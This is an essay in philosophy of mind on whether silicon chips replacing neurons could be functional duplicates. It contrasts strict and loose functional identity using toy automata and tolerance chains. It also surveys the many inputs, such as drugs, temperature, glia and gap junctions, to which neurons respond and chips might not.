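# Could a silicon brain be a functional duplicate? Strict and loose functional identity, and the problem of differing responses to inputs

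## The thought experiment of replacing neurons with chips

In the neuron replacement thought experiment, a person's neurons are replaced, a few at a time, with electronic parts that do the same job, until no nerve cells remain. Philosophers have used it since at least 1980 to ask whether a mind depends on what its brain is made of or only on what the brain's parts do. The thought experiment depends on how strictly we read "do the same job". It could mean that a chip matches its neuron exactly, for any input and forever, or only that it matches closely enough, under ordinary conditions, for a while.

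### What a neuron does

A neuron is a cell with a voltage across its outer membrane. At rest, the inside is roughly 70 millivolts below the outside, because the cell pumps charged atoms (ions) across the membrane and the membrane leaks some kinds more readily than others. Signals from other cells raise or lower this voltage. If it rises past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, sodium ions rush in, and the voltage shoots up and falls back within a millisecond or two. This spike, or action potential, travels down the cell's output fibre (the axon) to the synapses, its junctions with other cells. At most synapses, the spike makes the axon's tip release a chemical, the neurotransmitter, from tiny sacs (vesicles). The neurotransmitter crosses a narrow gap and acts on the next cell's membrane, slightly changing that cell's voltage.

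In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed a much simpler picture, treating the neuron as a logic device that either turns on or does not. They argued that a network of such "all-or-none" units can perform simple calculations, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts. To copy a neuron of this kind, a chip would only have to turn on for the same combinations of incoming signals. But real neurons do more than spike. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, describes ion movements too weak to set off a spike, which contribute to the large-scale rhythms that an EEG picks up from the scalp. It is not obvious whether these movements are part of the neuron's function.

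### Functionalism and Putnam's octopus

The idea that silicon could replace neurons owes much of its appeal to functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects. Tissue damage causes pain, and pain causes the belief that one is in pain, the desire to be rid of it, and behaviour such as crying out or nursing the injury. For a functionalist, any internal state with these causes and effects is pain, whatever it is made of. Similarly, a device counts as a mousetrap because it catches mice, whatever its materials.

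Functionalists drew support from multiple realizability, the claim that physically different systems can have the same kind of mental state. Hilary Putnam brought the claim into the philosophy of mind in 1967, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out his reasoning. He argued against the theory that every kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state. Mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and octopuses all seem able to feel pain. If the theory were true, one physical-chemical kind would have to occur in all these animals exactly when they are in pain, which is unlikely because their nervous systems differ so much. Putnam added that the identities were supposed to hold by natural law, so they would also have to cover every physically possible creature in pain, and these seem to include silicon androids. Since the theory was meant to cover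 every kind of mental state, a single counterexample would refute it.

This argument requires rather little similarity. Human pain and octopus pain share a rough causal role and not much else, and nobody supposes that an octopus brain could replace a particular human brain. The replacement scenarios require much more similarity, because silicon must take over one person's brain piece by piece without changing how that brain works.

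### Pylyshyn's chips and Cuda's homunculi

The early scenarios came out of a dispute with John Searle. In 1980 Searle argued that running the right program is not enough for understanding. In his example, a man in a room who follows written rules for shuffling Chinese characters may give perfect answers without understanding any Chinese. Some critics replied that a program might instead reproduce every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle answered that such a program would copy the formal sequence of firings but leave out the brain's causal powers.

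Pylyshyn (1980), in *The 'causal power' of machines*, a commentary on Searle's article, replied with what Godfrey-Smith thinks was perhaps the first replacement scenario. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes the passage. Integrated circuit chips replace more and more of the cells in your brain, each programmed to have the same input-output function as the cell it replaces. Pylyshyn wrote that you would in all likelihood keep speaking just as you do now, except that you would eventually stop meaning anything by it. He was describing what he thought Searle's position implied, not making his own prediction. The passage specifies the chips only by their input-output function and doesn't mention sensors, chemistry or surgery.

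The same encyclopedia entry describes a variant in which one of Otto's neurons fails and surgeons install an artificial neuron beside it, with tiny wires running to the synapses on the failed cell's body. When other neurons stimulate the device, a light goes on in Searle's room. Searle doesn't know what the light is for, but he follows a program to work some valves and switches, and a radio link makes the device release neurotransmitter from artificial vesicles. The input is stimulation at the synapses and the output is neurotransmitter, so if the device behaves just as the cell once did, the rest of Otto's nervous system will carry on unchanged. But a single light shows Searle only that some stimulation has occurred, whereas a neuron's response also depends on which synapses were active, how strongly, and in what order, so the signal is presumably meant to be richer.

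Cuda (1985), in *Against Neural Chauvinism*, also argued against Searle, who had denied that functional equivalence to a human being, even at the level of neuron firings, suffices for conscious states. Cuda imagines replacing the neurons of a man named Fred with homunculi, tiny people who each call out the state that the replaced neuron would have been in. Homunculi at the edge of the replaced region also read the neurons that send signals into it and adjust the neurons that receive signals from it. Cuda thus stipulates that the homunculi match the neurons' states at each moment. This assumes that a neuron has states distinct enough to name, and somebody has to decide how finely to divide them.

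### Chalmers's two scenarios

Chalmers gave the neuron-replacement scenario its best-known form in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), where he used it to support the principle that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organization have the same experiences. He specifies a functional organization by listing its components, the possible states of each, and the rules by which each component's state depends on earlier states and inputs, and outputs depend on earlier states. This description leaves open what the components are made of. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share such an organization at a fine enough grain and are in corresponding states at the time in question. Without the second condition, Chalmers remarks, his sleeping twin might count as sharing his organization. The grain is fine enough if it determines how the system would behave in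 any situation. He thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough for a brain, and that a coarser level might be.

In his first, gradual scenario, surgeons begin by replacing a single neuron with a silicon chip that performs "precisely the same local function". Tiny transducers convert incoming electrical signals and chemical ions into a digital signal. The chip computes on that signal, and effectors convert the result into the appropriate electrical and chemical outputs. The surgeons then replace a neighbouring neuron. With two adjacent chips in place, they can replace the transducers and effectors between them with a digital link. They go on to replace larger and larger groups, with biochemistry remaining only at the edge of the silicon region, until no neurons are left. If the brain's glial cells (the non-neuronal cells that surround and support neurons) play a part in processing,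 chips replace them too. Throughout, the brain stays connected to a body, with sense organs supplying inputs and muscles carrying out movements.

The first chip had to handle ions and neurotransmitters because all its neighbours were cells. Without transducers, a chip surrounded by other chips handles only digital signals, so it cannot have the same function as the neuron in the sense of taking in and giving out the same physical things. The function they share must be a more abstract pattern of states and dependencies among those states.

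Chalmers retold the story in his 1996 book *The Conscious Mind*. As Mogensen (2024) summarises it in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, the series begins with a man named Dave and ends with an all-silicon system named Robot, with Joe about halfway. Silicon components replace Dave's neurons one by one, each performing the same fine-grained functional role as the neuron it replaces. Mogensen also mentions, but sets aside, the worry that getting neurons and silicon parts to interact properly would be seriously difficult. One could therefore accept that an all-silicon duplicate of a brain is possible and still doubt that the mixed brains are possible.

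In the second scenario, Chalmers supposes, in order to refute the idea, that he sees red where his silicon isomorph sees blue. He then considers the points in the series at which chips have replaced 10 percent of the brain, 20 percent, and so on. Ten unnoticeable steps cannot lead from red to blue, so at least two neighbouring systems must have noticeably different experiences, even though they differ in at most a tenth of their make-up. In the thought experiment, one is Chalmers and the other is a man named Bill, who has a silicon circuit where Chalmers has neurons. Surgeons install a copy of Bill's circuit in Chalmers's head as a backup, with a switch that connects either the neural circuit or the silicon one to the rest of his brain. Chalmers keeps the replaced portion small because, if the switch swapped half the brain, someone might reply that flipping it creates a new person, who would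 have no earlier experience to compare.

In the arrangement he mainly describes, the transducers of both circuits stay attached throughout, so both circuits receive the same signals and their states evolve together, though only one has its effectors connected. He also allows a version in which the idle circuit is cut off entirely, and says this would change only a few details. At least one of those details seems important, because isomorphs have to be in corresponding states. An isolated circuit would not receive the signals that change its counterpart's state, so somebody would have to set its state correctly at the moment of switching.

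### The premise and what it leaves open

In both scenarios, Chalmers relies on a condition he states in passing, that the replacement makes no difference to the system's functional organization as long as the chip has "the right input/output function". Pylyshyn sets much the same condition. Both assume that the chips meet it rather than presenting this as a finding about silicon. When Chalmers considers the objection that no chip could perform even the local function of a neuron, he answers that a silicon isomorph would then be impossible, and silicon systems would be irrelevant to his principle. He responds similarly to Searle's suggestion that a person might slide into paralysis as the chips went in, since a paralysed patient no longer has the original organization. The stipulation means that the limits of silicon hardware don't count against the principle, but also that we can't apply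 the principle to an actual device until someone shows that the device meets the condition.

The premise is that *C*(*h*) = *N*(*h*), where *h* is everything that has reached a neuron up to some moment, *N*(*h*) is what the neuron then does, and *C*(*h*) is what the chip would do after the same history. Applying this premise requires specifying which histories *h* ranges over, what counts as something the neuron "does", how strictly to read the equals sign, and how far into the future the equation must hold.

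Chalmers mentions electrical signals and chemical ions as inputs. Ned Block, in a reply that Godfrey-Smith quotes, points out that neurons also affect one another through transmitter that seeps slowly into the fluid between cells, and through gap junctions, direct connections that let many types of molecule flow from one neuron into the next. A chip with sensors only at the synapses would miss both, though Block grants the scenario for the sake of argument. Even a complete list of channels would not settle which patterns of input the chip must handle correctly. It might have to match the neuron over every pattern that physics allows, or only over those that this person's brain will in fact deliver. This person may never have a high fever or a general anaesthetic, so we would have to decide whether a chip that would respond wrongly to one has the right function in the meantime.

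The same difficulty arises for outputs. Spikes and released transmitter are the obvious candidates, but molecules that leave through gap junctions and the neuron's small contribution to the brain's electrical rhythms could also count. One could also measure output much further downstream, such as in speech. Pylyshyn's patient keeps talking as before, which might be possible even if some of the chips fired a little differently from the cells they replaced. Chalmers's definition is stricter because it requires each component to match.

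Godfrey-Smith presses hardest on how exact the match must be. A process might take a millisecond longer in the silicon version, or a few more ions might cross a membrane. He regards the question of how closely a "perfect" duplicate must match the original's timing as ill-posed, because there are only degrees of functional similarity. Chalmers has set different standards at different times. In 1995 he described the chip as performing "precisely" the neuron's function. In his 1996 book, he wrote of duplicating our cognitive capacities that "a close approximation is as good as the real thing". He also concedes that a circuit much faster or slower than the original could not simply be inserted into a working brain, and proposes running the experiment on a sped-up or slowed-down version of the system instead.

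Godfrey-Smith notes that neurons change as a result of their own normal activity and do not respond to the "same" stimulus twice in the same way. A chip that copied a neuron's responses perfectly on the day of the operation would therefore stop matching it, unless the chip changed as the neuron would have. The match might need to last only minutes in the switch scenario, but in the gradual one it has to last through the whole series of operations and whatever life follows. By then the original neuron is gone, so the chip has to be compared with how the neuron would have behaved if the surgeons had left it alone.

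## What it means for two systems to do the same thing

Pylyshyn specified his chips only by their inputs and outputs, whereas Chalmers also required their internal states to correspond. Some devices much simpler than neurons show why these conditions differ.

### Inputs, states and parts

*A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012, written in 1993) starts from the finite-state automaton. We specify one by listing its possible inputs, internal states and outputs, and giving a rule that maps each combination of state and input (*S*, *I*) to a new state and an output (*S*′, *O*′). The state serves as memory, since the device's past can affect its later outputs only through its present state.

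Suppose four devices each receive either a pulse or nothing once a second. Each keeps a lamp on whenever the number of pulses it has received so far is odd.

- The Toggle has one switch, which flips at every pulse. The lamp is on when the switch is on.
- The Wheel has positions 0 to 3 and moves forward one position at every pulse, going from 3 back to 0. The lamp is on at positions 1 and 3.
- The Counter has a left switch and a right switch. A pulse always flips the right switch, and flips the left one only if the right one was on. The lamp is on when the right switch is on.
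- The Ring also has two switches. At a pulse, the left switch takes the right one's old setting, and the right switch takes the opposite of the left one's old setting. The lamp is on when the two settings differ.

With 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", and the left switch written first, the devices go through these states:

| Pulses so far | Toggle | Wheel | Counter | Ring | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
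| 0 | 0 | 0 | 00 | 00 | off |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 01 | 01 | on |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 11 | off |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 11 | 10 | on |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 00 | 00 | off |

The lamps on all four devices match after every possible sequence of pulses, so the devices have the same input-output behaviour, which is the weakest kind of sameness.

Functional isomorphism is a stronger relation, in which each state of one system has a counterpart in the other and the counterparts follow one another in the same order. Putnam (2010), in *Philosophy and our mental life*, a paper from the 1970s, argued that it doesn't matter to our mental life whether we consist of matter or soul-stuff. In a passage that Murphy (2025) quotes, Putnam gives the example of an electrical computer that is isomorphic to one made of cogs and wheels. The Wheel, the Counter and the Ring are isomorphic, but the Toggle isn't isomorphic to any of them,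 because its two states can't be paired one to one with their four.

One could object that the Wheel's positions 0 and 2 are a single state, since they never lead to different outputs. If we group 0 with 2 and 1 with 3, the Wheel has the same two-state organization as the Toggle. Chalmers's definition of when a physical system implements an automaton allows this grouping. Any two finite, deterministic machines that agree on every input history will share some automaton if we group their states coarsely enough. So the Toggle and the Wheel differ only under a description that separates position 0 from position 2. Under Putnam's general definition, two systems are functionally isomorphic if some isomorphism makes both of them models of the same psychological theory, so whether they are isomorphic also depends on which states the theory distinguishes.

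The distinction between behaviour and states separates functionalists from behaviourists, who defined mental states as dispositions to act in certain ways given certain sensory inputs. Block explains in *Troubles with Functionalism* that, for functionalists, a mental state disposes you both to act and to have further mental states, given your inputs and the mental states you already have. Behaviourists and functionalists can therefore disagree about whether some possible organism has a mind. Putnam proposed in *The nature of mental states* that pain is a functional state of a whole organism, which he described as a probabilistic automaton, meaning that its transitions between states have probabilities. An isomorph of such an organism would presumably have to match those probabilities too.

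Sameness of parts is stronger still. In what Chalmers calls a combinatorial-state automaton, the overall state is a list of the states of the parts, and each part normally corresponds to a separate region of the physical system. The rule gives each part's next state as a function of the inputs and the previous states of all the parts. The Counter and the Ring are isomorphic as wholes, but we can't match their parts. The Counter's right switch flips regardless of the left one's state, while each of the Ring's switches depends on the other. If we glue the left switch in each system in the "off" position, the Counter's lamp still works as before, but the Ring's lamp comes on at the first pulse and stays on.

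This matters if we replace a system piece by piece. Suppose we replace the Counter's right switch with the Ring's, which still takes the opposite of the left switch's old setting. The hybrid goes from 00 to 01 to 11, so its lamp is wrongly on after the second pulse. Two brains could likewise be isomorphic as wholes without having interchangeable parts. A replacement argument therefore needs the parts to match, at least at the level of the components the surgeons swap.

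Chalmers notes that for every finite combinatorial-state automaton there is an ordinary finite-state automaton with the same input-output behaviour, so describing the parts adds no computing power, but it does make the description much harder for a physical system to satisfy. An automaton with 1,000 parts, each with 10 possible states, has 10^1000 overall states, and a system that implements it must make the right transition from each. Brown, in *Combinatorial-State Automata and Models of Computation*, objects that these automata are too powerful, because they can perform any computation in a single step, and that they don't represent algorithms clearly. For a brain, one could reduce the problem by letting each neuron's next state depend only on its own state and on the few cells that act on it directly, which is also closer to the anatomy.

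At all three strengths, the comparison covers what the systems would do in other circumstances as well as what they do on one occasion. Putnam later argued that every ordinary open system, such as a rock, implements every finite-state automaton. Over seven minutes a rock passes through a series of physical states, and we can label these A, B, A, B and so on to fit the automaton we have in mind. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that the labels match only a single run. A real implementation would go from A to B however it had got into A, and would also make the right transitions from states that never come up in that run.

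He then showed that even this stronger condition is easy to meet if the automaton has no inputs. The system needs only a clock and a dial, which is any part that stays at whatever setting it has. Each dial setting represents a different starting state, and the ticks of the clock represent the states that follow. Many ordinary objects contain parts like these. Having the same state transitions is therefore a demanding test of sameness only when the systems also have to respond to varied inputs, or when their parts have to correspond.

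### Agreement within a tolerance

A switch is either on or off, but a neuron's voltage varies continuously and its spikes can come at any moment. No chip will match it exactly in these respects, so we need a definition that allows for differences. Let *A* and *B* be two systems that start in matched states, and let *A*(*u*, *t*) be the output of *A* at time *t* when it has received the input history *u*. The systems are loosely functionally identical if

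*d*(*g*[*A*(*u*, *t*)], *g*[*B*(*u*, *t*)]) ≤ ε, for every *u* in *C* and every *t* from 0 to *T*.

Here *C* is the input class, the set of input histories over which the systems must agree (it no longer denotes the chip). The grain *g* turns a raw output into a coarser or finer description, and *d* measures the distance between two such descriptions. The tolerance ε is the largest distance that still counts as "the same", and *T* is how long the agreement must last. The starting states must match because two Toggles that begin in opposite positions will disagree forever, even though they follow the same rule.

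Strict functional identity is the limiting case, in which *C* contains every physically possible input, *g* is as fine as possible, ε is zero and *T* is unbounded. "Loose" and "strict" aren't standard terms; philosophers usually speak of grain, approximation or degrees of similarity.

Strict functional identity would require a silicon chip to respond exactly as a neuron does to every physically possible input, including acid, boiling water and a hammer. At the finest grain, its outputs would also have to match, including the heat it gives off and every molecule that leaves it. The chip would have to break down in acid just as a cell does. It is hard to see how anything could do this without being physically almost the same as a neuron. Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, state that the more finely we specify a property, the fewer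 materials are likely to be able to realize it. A corkscrew can be made from many materials, but few will do if it must be moulded plastic in one particular configuration. They accept that a silicon part probably can't preserve all of a neuron's relevant functions, but deny that this settles whether consciousness of some other kind could exist in other materials.

The lamp devices seem to do exactly the same thing only because we described nothing except pulses and lamps. A real wheel would click and take a moment to turn.

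Two threshold units, simple model neurons that each spike when their input reaches a certain level, show how the settings work. Unit A spikes 2 ms after its input reaches that level, and unit B spikes 3 ms after. Sufficiently strong inputs arrive at 0, 10 and 20 ms, so A spikes at 2, 12 and 22 ms and B at 3, 13 and 23 ms. If we use a 10 ms grain, counting spikes in successive 10 ms windows, both units produce one spike in each window, so they match with a tolerance of zero. If we use a 1 ms grain, A's spikes always fall in windows where B has none, so the units no longer match.

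Even the match at 10 ms depends on when the inputs arrive. If the first input arrives at 7.5 ms, A spikes at 9.5 ms and B at 10.5 ms, so the spikes fall in different windows. With inputs at random times, this would happen to about one spike in ten. We can avoid the problem by pairing the spikes and comparing their times directly. With ε set at 1 ms, the units then match whenever the inputs arrive.

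Grain and tolerance are therefore different. A coarse grain removes some differences before we compare the outputs, while a tolerance accepts some of the differences that remain. A coarser grain isn't always more lenient. If one system spikes at 9.5 ms and the other at 10.5 ms, they pass a test with a tolerance of 1 ms. But if we sort the spikes into 10 ms windows, they fall in different windows, so each window contains a spike from one system and none from the other.

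The other settings also matter. Suppose B's delay grows by a thousandth of a millisecond each time it spikes, and we allow a tolerance of 2 ms. The units differ by 1 ms at the start, so with a spike every 10 ms they will match for about 1,000 spikes, or ten seconds. If *T* were five seconds, we would miss the drift. A narrower *C* would also make a match easier to get. We also have to choose *d*, and the right choice isn't obvious when outputs differ in more than one way. For example, it isn't clear whether one missing spike is a bigger difference than ten late ones.

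### Chains of near matches

Strict identity is transitive, so if A matches B and B matches C, A matches C. Loose identity isn't transitive when the tolerance is above zero. Suppose a neuron spikes as soon as its input reaches threshold, the chip that replaces it spikes 0.8 ms late, and a second chip that replaces the first spikes 1.6 ms late. With a tolerance of 1 ms, the first chip matches the neuron and the second chip matches the first, but the second chip doesn't match the neuron.

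If each of *n* successive replacements is within ε of the one before, the last could differ from the original by as much as *n*ε. A surgeon who upgrades a chip every year and checks each new model only against the previous one might find nothing wrong at any step, yet end up with a chip that is very different from the original neuron. To prevent this, she would have to check every model against a record of that neuron.

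This also affects Chalmers's principle that systems with the same fine-grained functional organization have the same experiences. Having exactly the same experience is transitive. If any two systems within some tolerance of each other had exactly the same experience, every system in a chain of near matches would have it too, including systems at opposite ends that work quite differently. Anyone who defines "the same organization" by a tolerance should therefore claim only that near matches have similar experiences, which allows small differences in experience to add up along the chain.

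We could avoid this by setting ε to zero and relying on grain alone. "Having the same spike count in every 10 ms window" is transitive, and it sorts systems into definite kinds. But then two systems whose spikes differ by a tiny fraction of a millisecond could count as different kinds, because a spike might fall just before a window boundary in one system and just after it in the other. It would be strange if a difference in experience depended on where we drew the windows.

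### Godfrey-Smith on degrees of similarity

Godfrey-Smith thinks philosophers have gotten used to treating functional sameness as all or nothing, and he credits the philosopher Rosa Cao with persuading him that this is a mistake. He points out that the classic functionalist discussions mostly ignored time. Functionalists specified a table of states, much like the rules for the lamp devices, and a system that went through the table counted as having the function however long it took. Microsoft Word, for example, runs faster on some computers than on others, but it runs on all of them. In a brain, some facts about timing clearly matter to how it works, including whether parallel processes happen at the same moment. Other details of timing probably don't matter much, but changing them still makes the brain's processes different. Actions can also differ in minor details, since you may lift your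 arm a millimetre higher today than yesterday.

This is why he complains that the question about a "perfect" duplicate's timing is ill-posed. Whether a silicon brain is a functional duplicate isn't a definite question until we specify a grain and a tolerance. The answer might well be yes if the tolerance is generous, but at the strictest grain and tolerance it is almost certainly no. We can't have a duplicate that is perfect in every functional respect and differs only in its material.

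A natural approach is to choose the grain, or level of detail, that matters and ignore anything finer. Chalmers does roughly this when he asks only for a grain fine enough to determine how the system would behave. But Godfrey-Smith argues in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* that behavioural dispositions can also be described at finer or coarser grains. Two speakers might be disposed to say the same sentence but differ in its timing, or in how much it varies from one occasion to the next. We would therefore have to decide which differences in behaviour count before we could find out which level of the brain is fine enough.

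I don't think this makes the reply hopeless. If we only care whether a patient will give the same answers in conversation, we can ignore small differences in how long she takes to give them, and work backwards to how precise her neurons need to be. Chalmers has also suggested using the random variation in a neuron's normal behavior to set how much difference we tolerate.

It is harder to know which differences to ignore when the question is about experience. Godfrey-Smith holds that if a process underlying an experience lasts a millisecond longer, the experience differs too, though very slightly. He also says that experience has coarse features, such as being in pain, and fine ones, such as being in a particular kind of pain. That seems to allow the modest conclusion that a rough functional match supports a rough similarity in experience.

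Godfrey-Smith allows that a physically different system, even a computer of present-day design, might reproduce everything that matters much. He doubts that present-day hardware would do so because he thinks some fine-grained functional properties of living cells matter more to the mind than people usually suppose. These include the small computations inside each cell and the way cells maintain themselves and control their boundaries. His claim about cells is separate from his view that functional similarity comes in degrees, so one could accept that view and still think a fairly low degree is enough.

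### Duplication relative to a scientific model

We could take the grain from science instead of choosing it by intuition. Brinz (2026) develops such a proposal in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, starting from Searle's remark about machines with causal powers equivalent to those of brains. Copying all the causal powers of a Chinese speaker's brain would mean copying all her memories and emotions, which is surely more than it takes to understand Chinese. Brinz therefore requires only the powers relevant to the phenomenon we are interested in, and he uses scientific models to identify them.

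A model, on his account, consists of a mathematical structure and two interpretations. One interpretation assigns measurable properties to the variables, and the other assigns causal processes to the rules by which the variables change. The same mathematics can belong to different models. Physicists can use Kepler's equations for planets, held by gravity, or for a hydrogen atom's electron, held by electrical attraction.

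His main example is a model of forest fires by Drossel and Schwabl. Each cell of a grid is empty, holds an unburned tree or holds a burning tree, and someone sets the tree in the middle alight. At each step an unburned tree catches fire if a neighbouring tree is burning, burning trees turn into empty spaces, and nothing else changes. Brinz compares three ways of running the model:

- A laptop stores each cell in a pair of tiny capacitors, which are charged or uncharged. Their states follow the model step for step, but no part of the laptop has the property of being an unburned or burning tree.
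- Students place candles on a chessboard, then light and remove them by hand according to the rules. Things really burn here, but the fire spreads because of what the students decide to do.
- Students set out matches close enough together for each burning match to light its neighbours, and then light one in the middle.

Brinz counts the laptop and the candles as simulations because their states map onto the states of the model. Only the matches duplicate a forest fire. He requires that a duplicate's measurable properties be isomorphic to the model's states, be the properties the model is about, and change through the same kind of causal process, here the spread of heat.

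He then applies this to a model of the mammalian brain by Izhikevich and Edelman, with a million spiking neurons and half a billion synapses. Researchers have simulated it on a cluster of 60 processors. To duplicate a brain relative to this model, Brinz argues, a system would have to meet at least six criteria:

1. It contains vast numbers of objects with the measurable electrical properties of neurons, and vast numbers with those of synapses.
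2. The neuron-like objects produce spikes.
3. Their activity depends on the transport of ions.
4. Dopamine and enzymes regulate the synapse-like objects.
5. The synapse-like objects change their strength over both short and long periods.
6. The objects connect to one another in the appropriate way.

Brinz thinks existing devices meet most of these criteria individually. For instance, Mahowald and Douglas built a silicon circuit in 1991 that responds to an injected current with the same pattern of spikes as a cell from the cortex, although its voltage scale is ten times larger. No existing computer comes close to meeting all six criteria.

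By this standard, the chip in Chalmers's scenario would not duplicate a neuron even if its outputs were perfect, because it computes with digital signals while the cell uses flows of ions. Brinz restricts how a system produces its outputs as well as what they are, so his standard isn't one of the settings of loose identity. A functionalist will probably object that the third and fourth criteria simply assume that the brain's chemistry matters.

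This complaint has some merit. Izhikevich and Edelman described their model as phenomenological, meaning that they deliberately avoided proposing specific causal processes. Brinz takes the neurons' causal processes from the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a more detailed account of how ion channels produce spikes, because Izhikevich presented his neuron equations as an efficient version of that model. This reading is fair, but the requirement of ion transport depends on it.

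Brinz also describes a kind of duplication that doesn't depend on the material. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. If one gate uses voltages and another uses magnetization, each duplicates the other relative to the model of an AND gate, but not relative to a model of electrical circuits. To duplicate a neural network, he requires a system to have parts that interact as the model's parts do, with measurable quantities proportional to the activity of the model's neurons and the strength of its connections. Ordinary digital computers don't meet this requirement because they store each number as a pattern of charges, typically in 32 capacitors, and the charges aren't proportional to the number. He thinks analog chips could meet it for simple models if they use memristors, components whose electrical resistance changes with the current that has flowed through them.

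Brinz recognizes that no two natural systems are exactly isomorphic, so he lets the duplicate's measurements differ from the target's by a margin of error. He takes this margin, ε, from the standards for judging whether the model is adequate, which gives it a basis in scientific practice. But allowing a margin also brings back the problem with chains. Without margins, Brinz can argue that two systems isomorphic to the same model must be isomorphic to each other. With a margin of 1 ms, one system could run 1 ms ahead of the model and another 1 ms behind it, which puts them 2 ms apart. He avoids this by comparing the duplicate directly with its target, though a duplicate of a duplicate might still differ from the original target by more than the margin.

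The choice of model matters more than the margin. Brinz points out that a total artificial heart, made of metals and ceramics, duplicates a human heart relative to models of fluid flow. A heart that researchers 3D-printed from human tissue duplicates it relative to models of anatomy and immunology, but it can't pump blood. A patient with heart failure needs something to pump her blood, so we know to give her the artificial heart. But if a patient needs new neurons and wants her experiences to stay the same, we would have to know which model of the brain includes everything her experiences depend on. The two sides of the replacement debate disagree about which model that is.

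## What a neuron responds to and a chip does not

A chip can copy a neuron's response to something only if that thing also affects the chip. The replacement scenarios mostly cover electrical signals and synaptic chemicals, but a living neuron responds to many other things.

In one sense, everything physical affects a neuron. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, notes that even Pluto's gravity pulls on each of your brain cells. To exclude such cases, he counts something as an input to a whole brain only if its influence depends on the affected part belonging to a brain. A similar rule works for single cells. Gravity doesn't count, because it pulls on a neuron just as it would on a speck of sand with the same mass. A puff of neurotransmitter does count, because it changes the neuron's voltage but would have little effect on the sand.

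### What reaches the cell

A neuron's fastest chemical input is the transmitter released at its synapses. Glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter, opens channels in the receiving cell for only a few milliseconds, so inputs usually have to arrive close together to produce a spike. Another transmitter, GABA, usually makes a spike less likely. At many synapses, timing also has a lasting effect, because transmitter that arrives just before the cell spikes strengthens the synapse and transmitter that arrives just after weakens it.

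Some of this input never affects the axon. Cao (2022) notes in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* that a single dendrite, one of the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs, can produce a local spike and release transmitter nearby while rarely affecting the cell body. A chip that reproduced only the axon's spikes would leave out these local effects.

Some transmitters, such as dopamine and serotonin, often seep into the fluid between cells and reach receptors some distance away. Many of these receptors start a chain of reactions inside the cell instead of opening a channel directly. The reactions change how easily the cell's channels open, or how many receptors it keeps at a synapse, for seconds or much longer. The cell may produce no output at the time, but the next burst of glutamate will produce more or fewer spikes than it otherwise would have.

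Nitric oxide is a small molecule that passes straight through membranes, so it doesn't need a receptor on the outside of the cell, and it spreads in all directions from wherever a cell makes it. Inside a neuron it sets off reactions that alter the strength of synapses and the distribution of receptors. Godfrey-Smith points out that blood vessels and glial cells also release it and take it up, so some of the nitric oxide a neuron receives doesn't come from neurons.

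Gap junctions carry electric current as well as molecules, so a neuron's voltage rises and falls partly with its neighbour's. Some of these molecules carry signals within cells, so a reaction that begins in one neuron can continue in another without either spiking.

Glial cells also supply inputs to neurons. Astrocytes, star-shaped glia that wrap around synapses, can release glutamate. Cao cites experiments on slices of hippocampus (a region important for memory) in which this glutamate affected the neurons' activity. She also cites work on fruit flies in which astrocytes directly controlled behaviours such as the startle response. Over longer periods, glia release a growth factor that helps neurons adjust their sensitivity when activity has been too high or too low.

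A neuron uses glucose and oxygen from the blood to make ATP, the molecule that powers its ion pumps. If the blood supply fails, the pumps slow down, the ion differences across the membrane shrink, and the cell stops working normally. Thagard (2022), in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, mentions strokes, heart attacks and asphyxiation as events that kill neurons in this way. A chip with its own battery would keep responding like a healthy neuron after the patient's heart had stopped. Even if that were welcome, the chip would not be responding as the original neuron would.

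Temperature changes the speed of nearly every process in a neuron. In the usual equations for a spike, the rates at which channels open and close roughly triple for every 10 °C of warming. A fever that takes the brain from 37 to 39 °C would multiply them by 3^0.2, or about 1.25. Spikes become briefer, and signals between cells speed up. Engineers design a digital chip's clock to be almost unaffected by temperature, so during a fever the chip's timing would no longer match that of the living neurons around it.

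Drugs affect a neuron because their molecules fit its proteins. Propofol, a general anaesthetic, strengthens the effect of GABA, so the cell spikes less. Lidocaine blocks sodium channels, so a spike can't start or travel. Caffeine occupies the receptors for adenosine, a substance that builds up while we are awake and makes many neurons less active. None of these drugs would affect a chip that lacked sensors for them. An anaesthetist wouldn't notice one such chip among billions of neurons, but a patient whose brain consisted entirely of such chips would stay awake under propofol.

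This list is surely incomplete. *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"* adds the electric field that active cells generate, which can shift the voltage of neighbouring cells without any synapse between them. According to the post, the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to ignore processes like this.

### The same stimulus twice

Experiments bear out Godfrey-Smith's point that a neuron's own activity changes how it responds, even when its other inputs stay constant.

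*A computational paradigm for dynamic logic-gates in neuronal activity* (2014) describes an experiment on cortical neurons grown in a dish, with drugs blocking their synapses so that other cells could not influence them. The experimenters stimulated a neuron ten times a second and measured the delay before each spike. The neuron responded very reliably, but the delay grew by a few millionths of a second with each spike, adding up to a few milliseconds over a few hundred stimulations. Suppose a chip has a fixed delay that matches the cell's at the start, and we allow the two delays to differ by up to 1 ms. The match could fail in less than a minute because the cell's delay grows.

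Much slower changes occur too. Reinartz, Biro and colleagues (2014), in *Synaptic dynamics contribute to long-term single neuron response fluctuations*, describe variability in single neurons' firing over periods from milliseconds to several hours. To find out how much comes from the synapses, they devised a way to stimulate one neuron for long periods, either through its synapses or by triggering a spike in the axon that travels backwards to the cell body, bypassing the synapses. They found that changes in the synapses account for part of the variability.

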